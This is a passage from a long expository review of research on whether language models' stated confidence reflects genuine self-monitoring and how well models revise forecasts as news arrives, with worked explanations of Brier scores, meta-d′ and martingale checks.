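The simplest way to use confidence to allocate effort is to try the highest-rated problems first, but an agent with a backlog of tasks also has to decide how much effort to put into each. *TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Roy Dipta, 2026) gave 20 models sets of problems in mathematics, science, programming and expert knowledge. Each model had a budget of tokens (the words and word fragments it writes), based on how many it had previously used on the same problems. Before attempting any of them, the model had to choose which problems to try, in what order, and how much of the budget to allocate to each.

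The researchers scored each plan against records of which problems the model had solved and how many tokens it had used. Under a lenient rule, each problem used the number of tokens in its record, whatever the plan had allocated. Under a strict rule, if the model had allocated too few tokens to a problem, it lost all of them and got no credit. The benchmark compares the results with a random plan and with the best plan someone could make by looking at the records.

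Models fell well short of the best plans, and their scores dropped substantially under the strict rule. The budgeting errors remained even when the model had already solved every problem, so models misjudge how much work a success will take as well as having difficulty predicting success. Extended reasoning improved only some models' plans. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta did not let models revise their plans along the way, so an agent that can move effort between tasks as it works might waste less effort.

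### Confidence in forecasts

Success is harder to define for a forecast than for a coding task. A forecaster's confidence could refer to the chance that the outcome it considers most likely will occur, or to how close its probability is to the best available estimate. A study can easily measure the first when a user needs to know the second.

*LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) had seven models forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup before kick-off. For each match, a model gave probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win, then rated its overall confidence from 0 to 1. The researchers ranked these ratings separately for each model and set-up, because models used the scale differently.

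Forecasts made with higher confidence were more accurate. From the lowest confidence group to the highest, the average Brier score improved from 0.620 to 0.423, and the share of matches in which the outcome rated most likely occurred rose from 49.8% to 73.1%. These Brier scores add the squared errors for all three outcomes, so they look worse than scores for yes-or-no questions. A forecast that gave each outcome a one-third chance would score 0.667.

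This is useful to someone who wants to know which forecasts will probably have small errors. It is much weaker evidence that the models could judge their own skill, because some matches are simply more predictable than others. If a forecaster's probabilities are correct, its expected score on this scale is

$$1 - (p_{\text{home}}^2 + p_{\text{draw}}^2 + p_{\text{away}}^2)$$

If the forecast probabilities are correct, the expected Brier score is 0.405 for an uneven match with probabilities of 75%, 15% and 10%, and 0.646 for a close one with 45%, 28% and 27%. A forecaster that reported high confidence whenever there was a strong favourite could therefore produce a difference like the one Schröder and colleagues found, even if it could not tell which of its probabilities were wrong. Comparing confidence ratings among matches with similar probabilities would show whether the ratings add any information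 beyond the probabilities themselves.

Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, tested how well models judge their own performance on a whole prediction task, in which they predict the same fact for every case in a dataset. They gave four models rows of data about people, flights and other cases, and asked for the probability of a fact missing from the row, such as that a patient had diabetes or a flight was late. The outcomes were already settled, but the data did not fully determine them, so the models had to give probabilities as they would for future events.

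The models also read a description of each of 31 main tasks and rated how well they would do. The three smaller models' ratings had almost no relation to their performance. GPT-4o's ratings had some relation to its performance, but the spread of its predictions was a better guide. A model that gives nearly everyone the same probability is probably finding little useful information in the data. The spread accounted for about 60% of the variation in GPT-4o's performance across tasks and 27% for Llama 3.1 8B, one of the three smaller models. Anyone can measure the spread without knowing any outcomes, but the models still did badly on some tasks where their predictions were widely spread.

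Good performance on one task was also a poor guide to performance on another from the same dataset. Across 316 tasks, many of which the researchers made by hiding a different column of the data, differences between datasets accounted for only 19% of the variation in GPT-4o mini's performance. This rose to 53% after the researchers adjusted for how predictable each outcome was. So the model was better at some subjects than others, but a user who had seen it predict diabetes well could not safely assume that it would predict the same patients' blood pressure well.

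Ren and colleagues found that, within a task, predictions close to 0% or 100% tended to be more accurate than those near 50%, even when the probabilities were badly calibrated. AUROCs for separating right from wrong answers varied greatly, from about 0.4 to 0.9, and were highest on tasks the model was already good at. Extreme probabilities are therefore least safe to rely on in unfamiliar tasks, where a warning would be most useful.

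### Asking for something other than confidence

Asking for a confidence score may not be the best way to find out what a model can predict about its own success. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) had three models predict whether six other models would answer mathematics and logic questions correctly, and bet up to 100,000 units of imaginary money on each prediction. They were right on 168 of the 170 bets of 40,000 or more, compared with 74% of the bets of 1,000 or less.

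The largest bets were almost always right, which may be partly because the models had more money to stake in later rounds, when they were also more accurate. They received the results after each of four rounds, and their accuracy rose from 75% to 87%. But this can't fully explain the success of the largest bets, since average accuracy was only 87% even in the last round. These forecasts were about other models, and bets on a model's own future answers might be less reliable.

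*Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) draws on psychological research into how people evaluate situations. Twelve models answered questions from 38 tasks, then rated their confidence and six other things from 1 to 10, including how much effort a question had required and how able they were to answer it. Low effort and high ability usually predicted a correct answer better than high confidence did. Effort ratings were also less overoptimistic than confidence ratings. Ratings of pleasantness, self-esteem and relevance to the model's goals did little to predict whether an answer was correct. The paper leaves open whether any of these ratings come from genuine self-monitoring.

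For each group of models and level of difficulty, the most predictive rating had an average AUROC about 7 to 10 percentage points higher than confidence. This overstates the likely benefit to a user, because the researchers picked the best rating using the same answers they used to measure the gain. The more dependable finding is that effort was repeatedly the most predictive rating across models, especially on questions that required reasoning. Confidence and ability more often did best on questions that mainly required recalling facts.

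Those ratings came after the answers, but in a separate test on the harder tasks, models considered their confidence, effort or ability before deciding whether to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 28% of the questions right when it had to answer every one. When it could decline, 32% of its answers were right. This rose to 35% when it first considered its confidence, 39% when it considered effort, and 42% when it considered all three. Declining questions at random would have left the figure at 28%, so the model identified some of its likely failures in advance. Gemini 3 Flash gained less than one percentage point from any method, although its advance ratings contained useful information. Unlike the models in the contract experiment, it did not act on its estimates.

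Bhattacharyya and colleagues also score decisions to decline using F1, which combines the share of declined questions that the model would have got wrong with the share of its potential errors that it avoided. Claude's F1 was 0.59 when it considered effort and 0.49 when it considered confidence. But Claude would have scored 0.84 by declining every question, because most of its answers were wrong. The higher F1 could therefore come from declining more questions rather than choosing them better, so the accuracy figures are stronger evidence.

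The study did not include forecasting, where effort may be a less useful signal. A hard proof takes a lot of work and often goes wrong, but the result of a coin toss is uncertain even though the question takes little thought. Effort could help identify forecasts where the model has struggled with conflicting evidence, but still miss those where the outcome depends mostly on chance.

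## Does a model's stated confidence come from monitoring itself?

A language model's stated confidence comes partly from monitoring itself. It draws on an evaluation that forms inside the network as the model finishes its answer, before it has read any request for a rating. Models also act on such signals when they can decline to answer. But another model can usually predict which answers will be right about as well as the model that gives them, so much of what looks like self-knowledge may be a judgment of how hard the question is.

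### Four ways to read a model's confidence

Suppose a model answers "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia. The simplest way to get its confidence is to ask it how likely the answer is to be correct and take the number it writes.

A researcher who can see the model's output probabilities can instead check the probability it gave its answer. On a multiple-choice question, this is the probability of the chosen letter. For a longer answer, researchers usually average the tokens' log probabilities, so that answers don't score worse just for being long. In a variant called P(True), the researcher shows the model its answer, asks whether it is true, and compares the probabilities of "true" and "false" as the next word.

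Another method uses only the model's answers. The researcher asks the same question 20 times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and counts how often the model answers "Canberra".

The last method is a probe, a simple formula that predicts from a model's activations whether its answer is right. Activations are the internal numbers the network computes as it processes text. To fit the formula, the researcher records the activations for thousands of questions and marks each answer right or wrong. This requires access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give for their best systems.

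Different ways of measuring a model's confidence often disagree. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.4 between stated confidence and confidence from token probabilities in four models. According to Steyvers and Peters, token probabilities usually separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated numbers do. But when Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) had a model judge answers to multiple-choice questions in *Generalized Correctness Models*, its stated percentages did about as well as P(True) on answers from Llama 3.1 8B (AUROC 0.81 for both) and slightly better on answers from Gemma 3 27B (0.74 against 0.71).

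*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model's repeated answers all come from the same knowledge, so they are not independent evidence even when they agree. A model that has wrongly learned that Australia's capital is Sydney may answer "Sydney" 20 times out of 20.

These methods transfer unevenly to forecasts. Suppose the question is whether a ceasefire will last a month. The probability of "yes" as the next word estimates the chance that the ceasefire lasts, not how reliable that estimate is. P(True) has the same problem if the model answers "yes". If the model answers "40%", the outcome will never show whether that was true. A probe would need to be trained on many resolved forecasts, because single outcomes are noisy.

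A user can still run the forecast many times and compare the probabilities. If they all fall between 35% and 45%, the estimate is stable, whereas a spread from 10% to 80% suggests it is unreliable. A stable estimate can still be wrong if every run makes the same error. The user can also ask the model to rate its own estimate, but Dai and colleagues found that such ratings had little relation to the size of the error.

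### Separating self-knowledge from skill

Psychologists call a task type 1 and the judgment of one's own performance on it type 2. For example, deciding whether a sentence came from speech or writing is type 1, and rating one's confidence in that decision is type 2. A type 2 score, such as the AUROC for how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, depends partly on type 1 skill, so a more accurate model can score higher without being better at judging its own performance.

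Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, use the standard correction from psychology. It starts with d′, a measure of how well someone tells two kinds of thing apart:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The hit rate is the share of written sentences that the model calls written, and the false-alarm rate is the share of spoken sentences that it calls written. The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. A model with an 84% hit rate and a 16% false-alarm rate has a d′ of 1 − (−1), or 2. If the rates are 69% and 31%, d′ is 1.

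Meta-d′ is calculated from how well confidence ratings separate right from wrong answers. It is the d′ that an ideal observer, who uses all the available evidence when rating confidence, would need to separate them equally well. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives the M-ratio, or metacognitive efficiency. An M-ratio of 1 means that the ratings reflect all the information behind the answers, and 0.7 means that they lose some of it.

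Here are two invented models, with AUROCs calculated on the usual bell-curve assumptions:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 69% | 84% |
| d′ | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Meta-d′ | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| M-ratio | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| AUROC, right answers against wrong ones | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Y has a higher AUROC than X, but X makes better use of its information. Y's task is easier because most of its correct answers rest on strong evidence and its few errors come from unclear cases. If Y used all its information, its AUROC would be about 0.80.

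Servajean and Servajean applied this to OpenAI's GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it, with at least 10,000 sentences per task. After each answer, they rated their confidence from 1 to 5. M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so every model's ratings helped distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones, but less well than they ideally could.

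The correction mattered most in comparisons of one model's results on different tasks. GPT-5's AUROC differed significantly between tasks, but it mostly followed the model's skill, and the M-ratio did not differ significantly. The AUROC differences are therefore weak evidence that GPT-5 monitored itself better on some tasks than on others. In one comparison, Mistral on speech and writing had a higher M-ratio but a lower AUROC than DeepSeek on positive and negative sentences.

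### When there are more than two choices

Meta-d′ was designed for tasks with two possible answers, which include yes-or-no forecasts but not open-ended questions. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) explains that when researchers apply it to open-ended questions by treating "correct" and "incorrect" as the two choices, they calculate both d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of confidence against correctness. The ratio of the two then stays near 1 regardless of the model's self-knowledge. Cacioli had made this mistake in an earlier version of the paper.

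The replacement is a measure from information theory:

$$\text{Efficiency} = \frac{\text{information that confidence gives about correctness}}{\text{uncertainty about correctness beforehand}}$$

Efficiency is 0 if confidence is useless for picking out right answers and 1 if it identifies them perfectly. Cacioli measured it in four small open models, using token probabilities as confidence. Each model answered 8,000 factual questions at seven settings of randomness, for 224,000 answers in all. On the trivia questions, efficiency ranged from 0.15 for Gemma 2 to 0.30 for the base version of Llama 3, the least accurate of the four. Keeping only the more confident half of each model's answers raised Llama's accuracy from 48% to 74% and Gemma's from 63% to 80%. Gemma improved less but was still more accurate, so a user who only wants accurate answers might still prefer it.

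An earlier version also reported that less accurate models had more informative confidence. Cacioli withdrew this claim after finding that the automatic marking had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, mostly when the right name was inside a longer sentence. After corrections, the pattern weakened on one set of questions and disappeared on the other. Any measure of self-knowledge depends on accurate marking, because a model that appears to trust a wrong answer may have been right.

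### The confidence scale changes the answer

When models rate their confidence from 0 to 100, they use very little of the scale. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. For every model, just three numbers made up 78% to 92% of its confidence ratings. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 on 68% of the questions, but only 79% of those answers were right. GPT-5.2 most often reported 95.

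The models still preferred round numbers on scales that had few of them. On a scale from 3 to 38, fewer than a fifth of the available numbers are multiples of five, but the models chose one at least 58% of the time. Up to 21% of their answers were well outside the scale. The models' confidence ratings seem to reflect writing habits more than self-monitoring, though a crude rating can still carry some information.

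Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20, which raised every model's M-ratio by 0.03 to 0.08. A scale from 60 to 100 had the opposite effect, lowering GPT-5.2's M-ratio from 0.92 to 0.69. Cacioli's objection weakens both results, because the tasks were not two-choice tasks and Dai and Wang used the confidence ratings themselves to calculate d′. The scoring may also explain some of the drop on the narrow scale. Dai and Wang rescaled all ratings to run from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.9, or in a second version 0.95, as high confidence. A rating of 95 is above the 0.9 cutoff on the usual scale, but on the narrow scale it becomes 0.875 and falls below it.

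A 0–20 scale may still be worth trying for a model's confidence in its own answer, but it is a poor choice for the probability of an event. Its steps are 5 percentage points wide, so a forecaster could not distinguish 1% from 4%.

Stated confidence also differs between models for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested how well six models judged the age of an author. Their average confidence ranged from about 62 to 88 out of 100, and a rating predicted which model had produced it much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Confidence and correctness had a weak positive correlation of 0.12 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The correlation was negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o, so their more confident answers were slightly more likely to be wrong. Comparing an 85 from one model with a 70 from another may therefore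 not help a user decide which answer to trust.

### Where the stated number comes from

A model could evaluate its answer only when asked how confident it is, or it could form an evaluation while answering and retrieve it later. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found strong evidence for retrieval, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions.

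The researchers focused on the line break immediately after the answer. The model has not yet read the request for a rating at that point, because it processes text in order. They copied the activations from the line break after an answer the model had rated low to the line break after an answer it had rated high. The model's stated confidence in the second answer fell, although the question and answer had not changed, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between answers with similar ratings had no such effect, which suggests that the activations carried a level of confidence and not just the content of the other answer.

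The researchers also cut connections inside the network. Cutting the model's connections to the question and answer as it produced the rating changed its ratings no more than a control test did. When they cut the connection to the line break instead, about 21% of ratings changed, roughly double the control. That result came from a short prompt. With a longer one, the same cut had no effect, possibly because the information also travelled through the words in between.

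The stored evaluation contained information beyond the token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. Most of the findings held for a smaller Qwen model and Magistral Small, a model that reasons before answering.

These experiments rule out the idea that the model simply makes up a rating when asked for one. But a stored evaluation could be a judgment that the question is obscure, or that this kind of answer fits this kind of question, and any well-read outsider could make either judgment.

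### Do models act on their confidence?

The contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues could not show whether confidence caused the models' decisions or merely matched them. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested this by changing the confidence signal.

The study used 1,000 difficult factual questions with four options each. It first recorded the models' confidence without letting them decline, then repeated the questions with a fifth option for declining. OpenAI's GPT-4o declined 57% of the questions. For each extra 10 points of original confidence, measured from token probabilities, its chance of declining fell by about 12 points. It declined about half the time when its original confidence was 77%.

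Declining to answer some questions improved GPT-4o's accuracy less than it could have. The model got 64% of all the questions right, and 69% of those it chose to answer. Its token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.90 on a separate set of questions. By a rough calculation, a model with confidence that informative would be right more than 90% of the time if it answered only the 43% of questions it was most confident about. The prompt's warning that some questions might have no correct option, when all of them had one, may have been part of the problem.

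The researchers then calculated how Gemma 3 27B's activations differed between high-confidence and low-confidence answers, and added or subtracted that difference while the model answered 500 other questions. The model declined to answer 28% of the time without intervention, 66.5% when they pushed its confidence down as far as they could, and 7% when they pushed it up. They attribute about two thirds of the effect to probability moving from the "decline" option to the real answers, and about a quarter to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision.

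This is good evidence that something in the activations controls whether the model declines to answer, but weaker evidence that it is confidence in being right. The researchers chose their high-confidence and low-confidence cases by comparing the probability of the best answer with the probability of declining, so the difference they injected could include a plain tendency to decline. The two-thirds figure has a similar weakness, since moving probability away from the "decline" option makes declining less likely almost by definition. When the model was most cautious, it answered a third of the questions and got only 59% of those right, compared with 54% when it answered nearly all of them.

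In a final test, the prompt told models to decline whenever their confidence was below a given threshold, from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o declined more often at higher thresholds, and its original confidence still helped predict which questions it would decline. But it didn't follow the instruction literally. When its confidence was 80%, it declined half the time at a threshold of only about 46%. The first version of the instruction had little effect on Gemma, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used one that made it decline every time at a threshold of 100%. An operator who writes "answer only if you are 90% sure" therefore can't assume the model will use 90% as its cutoff.

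Servajean and Servajean found a related ability without asking models to state their confidence as a number. They told models that one of the two possible answers carried a high risk, and GPT-5 became more reluctant to give that answer in all three tasks. The other two models usually did too, though some of the shifts were too small to count.

### Could an outsider predict success just as well?

A student can see that an exam question looks hard without knowing anything about their own memory. If a model's confidence is only a judgment of how hard the question looks, another model reading the same question should predict the first model's success equally well.

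Kumaran, Daw and colleagues checked for question difficulty, measured as the share of repeated attempts that GPT-4o got right. Once they knew GPT-4o's confidence, difficulty added almost nothing to their predictions of when it would decline to answer. But this result is about why GPT-4o declines, and it leaves open whether an outsider could have produced equally good confidence estimates.

Models' ratings of how difficult a task is are a poor guide to whether they will succeed at it. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated the difficulty of tasks from a graduate economics exam from 1 to 10 without solving them. They recognised the very hardest tasks as hard, but for the rest, the ratings barely tracked which tasks they would get right. So even if a model's stated confidence only reflects how difficult it judges a task to be, that judgment may be poor.

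Xiao and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly, and trained Qwen2.5 72B to make the same predictions about Llama. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. The test could hardly have detected self-knowledge, because Llama answers about 78% of these questions correctly, so a predictor that always expected success would have scored about the same.

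When the predictors could also see Llama's answers, Qwen did better than Llama at judging them. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen knowing more of the correct answers. A user who wants an answer checked may do better to ask a stronger second model than to ask the first one how sure it is.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) made a more sensitive comparison in *Masked by Consensus*. They used probes to try to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, based on either its own activations or another model's activations on reading the question. They measured performance with AUROC, which a predictor cannot raise by always expecting success. Across all questions, a model's own activations gave no reliable advantage.

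That result could hide some self-knowledge. The models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so a good signal of one model's chances is also a good signal of the other's. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The model's own activations now had a small advantage on factual questions, typically about 0.02 in AUROC, but none on mathematics. The factual advantage appeared partway through the network and grew in later layers, which fits the idea that it reflects whether the model has recalled the fact.

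The restricted comparison probably overstates self-knowledge. Any signal of the other model's own success is misleading on these questions, because that model is right exactly when the first is wrong. But the same handicap produced no advantage in mathematics, so it is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The main tests used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, though one with 32 billion showed a similar pattern.

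Other studies have tested whether models can predict their own behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is correct. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a dispute about this. Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own responses did better than other models trained to predict them. Song and colleagues replied that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, and that a model is most similar to itself. In a newer test, *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two small models were trained to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers. Neither predicted these effects better than the other model did when trained on the same data.

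Even a clear advantage over outsiders would not prove that a model monitors itself. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that the model must also represent its own state as a state, for example by representing that it guessed an answer. A rule that prints a warning whenever some internal value is too high has access that outsiders lack, but it isn't introspection in this sense. The researchers retested experiments in which models seemed to detect that their activations had been altered. Four open models often reported tampering when only the wording of the prompt was unusual, so the models may have been detecting oddity in general. Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence so far is insufficient to establish self-monitoring, but they don't claim that models lack it.

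None of these comparisons used forecasts. The small self-advantage in factual recall probably carries over to forecasting only in part. This is because a model may detect that it cannot recall a prime minister's record, but it has no stored answer for what the prime minister will do next. The lack of a self-advantage in mathematics, where the model also has to work out an answer, supports this expectation.

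A record of past results may be more useful than self-examination. Xiao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3 8B, on the successes and failures of eight models. Its AUROC for judging Gemma 3 27B's answers was 0.865, against 0.811 for a version trained only on Gemma's record. It still ranked answers well on new questions, but its probabilities needed correcting with a sample of about 5% of the new results. In forecasting, those results are available only after the events, and by then the questions may have changed.

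## Do models revise their confidence properly as the situation changes?

A question about a ceasefire or an election may stay open for months, and a forecast that made sense in the first week can be badly out of date by the sixth. Single revisions are hard to judge because nobody knows exactly how far a piece of news should move a forecast. Over many questions, though, we can simply check whether the direction of a forecaster's next revision is predictable, which it shouldn't be if the forecaster is good.

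### What proper revision requires

Suppose a forecaster gives a ceasefire a 60% chance of lasting until the end of the month. Monitors will report tomorrow, and good and bad news are equally likely. If good news would raise the forecast to 80%, bad news should lower it to 40%, because the two possible forecasts must average 60%. A forecaster who would go to 80% on good news but stay at 60% on bad news expects to be at 70% tomorrow, and so should say 70% today. If $P(n)$ is the chance of each possible piece of news $n$, then

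$$\text{forecast today} = \sum_n P(n) \times \text{forecast after } n$$

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

Later revisions that continue in the same direction are a sign that a forecaster under-reacted to news, and revisions that reverse are a sign that it over-reacted. Suppose the right forecasts after the report are 80% for some ceasefires and 40% for others, but a cautious forecaster moves only to 70% and 50%. Its forecasts still average 60%, so the average doesn't reveal the error. But 80% of the ceasefires it puts at 70% will hold, so its forecasts for them will tend to keep rising. A forecaster that jumps to 90% and 30% will tend to move back towards the middle.

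Another check, devised by Augenblick and Rabin, compares how far forecasts move with how much their uncertainty falls. If $p$ is the forecast and $p(1-p)$ measures its uncertainty, the squared revisions should add up, on average, to the fall in $p(1-p)$. In the ceasefire example, either report moves the forecast by 0.2, which is 0.04 when squared, and $p(1-p)$ also falls by 0.04 on average, from 0.24 to 0.20. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies both checks to AI agents and warns that noisy measurements of a model's belief distort both checks.

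As with calibration, a forecaster that has no information about individual questions can pass these checks by giving every event the base rate and never revising that forecast.

### Drift without any news

A model's forecast can also change while it reasons, before any news arrives. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether the starting forecast predicted the direction of these changes. They fitted a straight line:

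$$\text{revision} = \beta_1 \times \text{starting forecast} + \beta_0$$

The slope $\beta_1$ should be zero. If it is positive, high forecasts tend to rise relative to low ones, so the model's reasoning reinforces its initial opinion. GPT-4o scored the belief expressed at each step of each model's reasoning.

The slope was positive in 51 of 54 tests in which a model reasoned alone, including all 18 on forecasting questions. It averaged 0.037 in forecasting, 0.086 in judging academic papers and 0.103 on contested questions of values. At a slope of 0.037, the gap between a forecast that starts at 80% and one that starts at 30% widens by about 2 percentage points per step of reasoning. When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, 12 of the 18 slopes were negative and none differed significantly from zero.

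Random errors in the starting scores would push the slope down, so the true drift could be larger. But written reasoning often starts with hedges and ends with a conclusion, and GPT-4o may have scored blunter wording as stronger belief. In a third of the tests, the model was also told to stick to its prior view. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old. The Claude Sonnet agents that grew steadily more confident during software repairs violated the averaging condition more clearly, since their next revision was predictable.

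### Small models against the Metaculus crowd

*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) tests how models revise their forecasts in response to news. Its benchmark, EvolveCast, has 1,613 pairs, each made up of a yes-or-no Metaculus question and a news item. The researchers treated each new comment on a question as a hint that something had happened, then picked the article from the preceding week that best matched the comment. A model forecast once as of the day the question opened, and again as of the article's date with its headline in the prompt. They compared the change in the model's forecast with the change in the crowd's forecast over the same period.

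One study concluded that models often revised their confidence in the right direction but by much too little. All six models were small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the systems that now lead forecasting tournaments.

The evidence on direction is also weaker than the conclusion suggests. When the researchers classed each shift as up, down or no change, the models' written forecasts agreed with the crowd on only 22% to 35% of the pairs, while random guessing would agree on a third. The best model reached 49% when asked for the direction instead of two probabilities, but dropped to 44% when given every news item since the question opened rather than only the latest.

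The larger models tended to answer "no change" when asked for a direction, which fits under-reaction. But the main measure of shift size was the squared difference between the two shifts, which doesn't show which one was bigger.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the test. Models answered on a scale from 1 to 10, so they could not match a 2-percentage-point shift in the crowd's forecast. The crowd's shift also reflected everything that had happened since the question opened, while the model usually saw one headline. The paper also describes converting the crowd's forecast into confidence in the outcome that eventually occurred, while the model always forecast the chance of "yes". If the researchers applied that conversion as written, a model that rightly lowered its forecast on a question that resolved "no" would count as moving the wrong way.

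Yuan and colleagues used the crowd's forecasts as their standard because a single outcome is a poor guide to what the right forecast was at an earlier date. That is a good reason when judging one revision, but crowds can be slow or react to news the model never saw, so a model can be marked down for revising correctly. Over thousands of revisions, luck largely averages out, and outcomes become the better standard.

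### Frontier models

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) compared models' probabilities with experimental outcomes. They gave models a biological hypothesis, such as that a drug lowers the activity of a gene in a certain type of cancer cell, and then showed them up to 16 related experimental results, one at a time. After each result, the models estimated the probability that the hypothesis was true. Another experiment, which the models did not see, had tested the hypothesis directly.

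GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, like the smaller models in the study, on average raised their forecasts after supporting results and lowered them after contrary ones, but they over-reacted. Igoe and colleagues measured the over-reaction in odds. For example, moving from 50% to 80% multiplies the odds by four, from 1:1 to 4:1. If the evidence justified only doubling the odds, the forecast should have risen to 67%. The order of the results also affected the models' forecasts, although the same evidence should produce the same final forecast in any order.

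Neither frontier model had a significantly better Brier score than a constant forecast of 50%, largely because their probabilities were too low. The researchers had chosen the hypotheses so that half were true, which the models could not know unless told. Telling them to start from 50% modestly improved their calibration. The low probabilities do not explain the over-reaction, because the researchers compared revisions that started from similar probabilities.

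News is much messier than experimental results. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replayed the news from January to March 2026 one day at a time while agents forecast 330 events. The agents could search all the articles published up to the simulated date, and chose which forecasts to revise and when. The questions were hard because the agents had to name the possible answers as well as give probabilities.

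The best agent, built on GPT-5.5, revised its forecasts daily, and its final top choice was correct on 24.8% of the questions. Without the daily news, that figure was 17.9%. When the agent forecast each question from scratch one day before the answer was known, it was 31.2%. Daily revision therefore captured only about half of the benefit of the news. The agent may have been influenced too much by its old forecasts, but it also had to keep up with hundreds of questions, whereas it made the fresh forecasts one question at a time.

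A second experiment is better evidence that agents get stuck with poor forecasts. Goel and colleagues started all the agents from the weakest agent's forecasts. After three months, every agent scored worse than if it had made no forecasts, even though the simulation had given them feedback that their forecasts were scoring badly. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had both beaten that baseline when they started from their own forecasts.

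Some agents made overconfident mistakes because they treated reasons they had written in their notes weeks earlier as established facts. But removing the notes made all three models in that test less accurate, partly because an agent without notes could swing towards a plausible story on weak evidence.

GPT-5.5 revised its forecasts well on some questions. Its forecasts of who would become Nepal's prime minister followed Polymarket's closely, with a short lag, and its Super Bowl forecasts moved before the market did. Its forecasts for the Grammys and a British by-election were much worse than the market's.

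Whether frontier models react too much or too little therefore seems to depend on the task. They over-reacted to successive experimental results but under-reacted when they had to decide for themselves whether to revisit an old forecast.

### What fresh news does in each subject

Giving a model news to read may make its forecasts worse. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* reports results for four models on 150 questions from the first half of 2025, both without news and with up to ten news extracts from before the question opened. The accuracy figures below are averages across all four models. The other two columns are for GPT-5 alone, and lower is better in both.

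| Subject | Accuracy, without and with news | GPT-5 Brier score | GPT-5 calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% → 59% | 0.26 → 0.23 | 0.20 → 0.14 |
| Sports | 52% → 59% | 0.28 → 0.23 | 0.26 → 0.25 |
| Politics | 67% → 68% | 0.21 → 0.18 | 0.17 → 0.12 |
| Geopolitics | 85% → 80% | 0.14 → 0.13 | 0.09 → 0.16 |
| Technology | 68% → 58% | 0.24 → 0.23 | 0.23 → 0.30 |
| Entertainment | 63% → 49% | 0.24 → 0.27 | 0.20 → 0.25 |

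On average across all subjects, news made almost no difference to accuracy. GPT-5's Brier score improved in every subject except entertainment, but its calibration got worse in three of the six. With only 25 questions per subject, many of these changes could be due to chance.

The Brier scores for at least one other model cannot be right. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly without news, yet its Brier score was 0.40. A forecaster whose probabilities are on the right side of 50% that often can't score worse than 0.34, even if it is completely certain every time it is wrong. The cause is probably the same mix-up between confidence in an answer and the chance of "yes" as in KalshiBench.

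Three cases show how news can mislead a model:

- **A change of subject.** Asked whether applications for MATS, an academic programme, would open in March, a model correctly said yes. The news search returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, and the model switched to no.
- **Rumour.** A model was 85% confident that US tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June. After reading headlines that they were likely to rise, it switched to yes with 65% confidence.
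- **Recent headlines.** A model gave the S&P 500 share index a 34% chance of being above 6,050 on 13 June, then went to 54% after reading about record highs. It was not.

The trucking case was a mistake regardless of the outcome. The share-index case is much weaker evidence of a fault, because an event with a 54% chance fails to happen nearly half the time.

### Keeping a running forecast

The Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, which *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* introduced in April 2026, makes a model state its forecast after every search. It works as follows:

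1. The model receives the question and a starting point. This is the market price if there is one, or else the usual frequency of such events.
2. It writes a "belief state", which contains a probability, the main evidence for and against, and the questions still open.
3. It chooses an action, such as a web search, reading a page or looking up a data series.
4. The program removes any results that postdate the forecast and adds the rest to the record. The model then writes a new belief state. This repeats for up to ten steps, or until the model submits its forecast.
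5. The program does all of this five times from scratch and averages the five forecasts.
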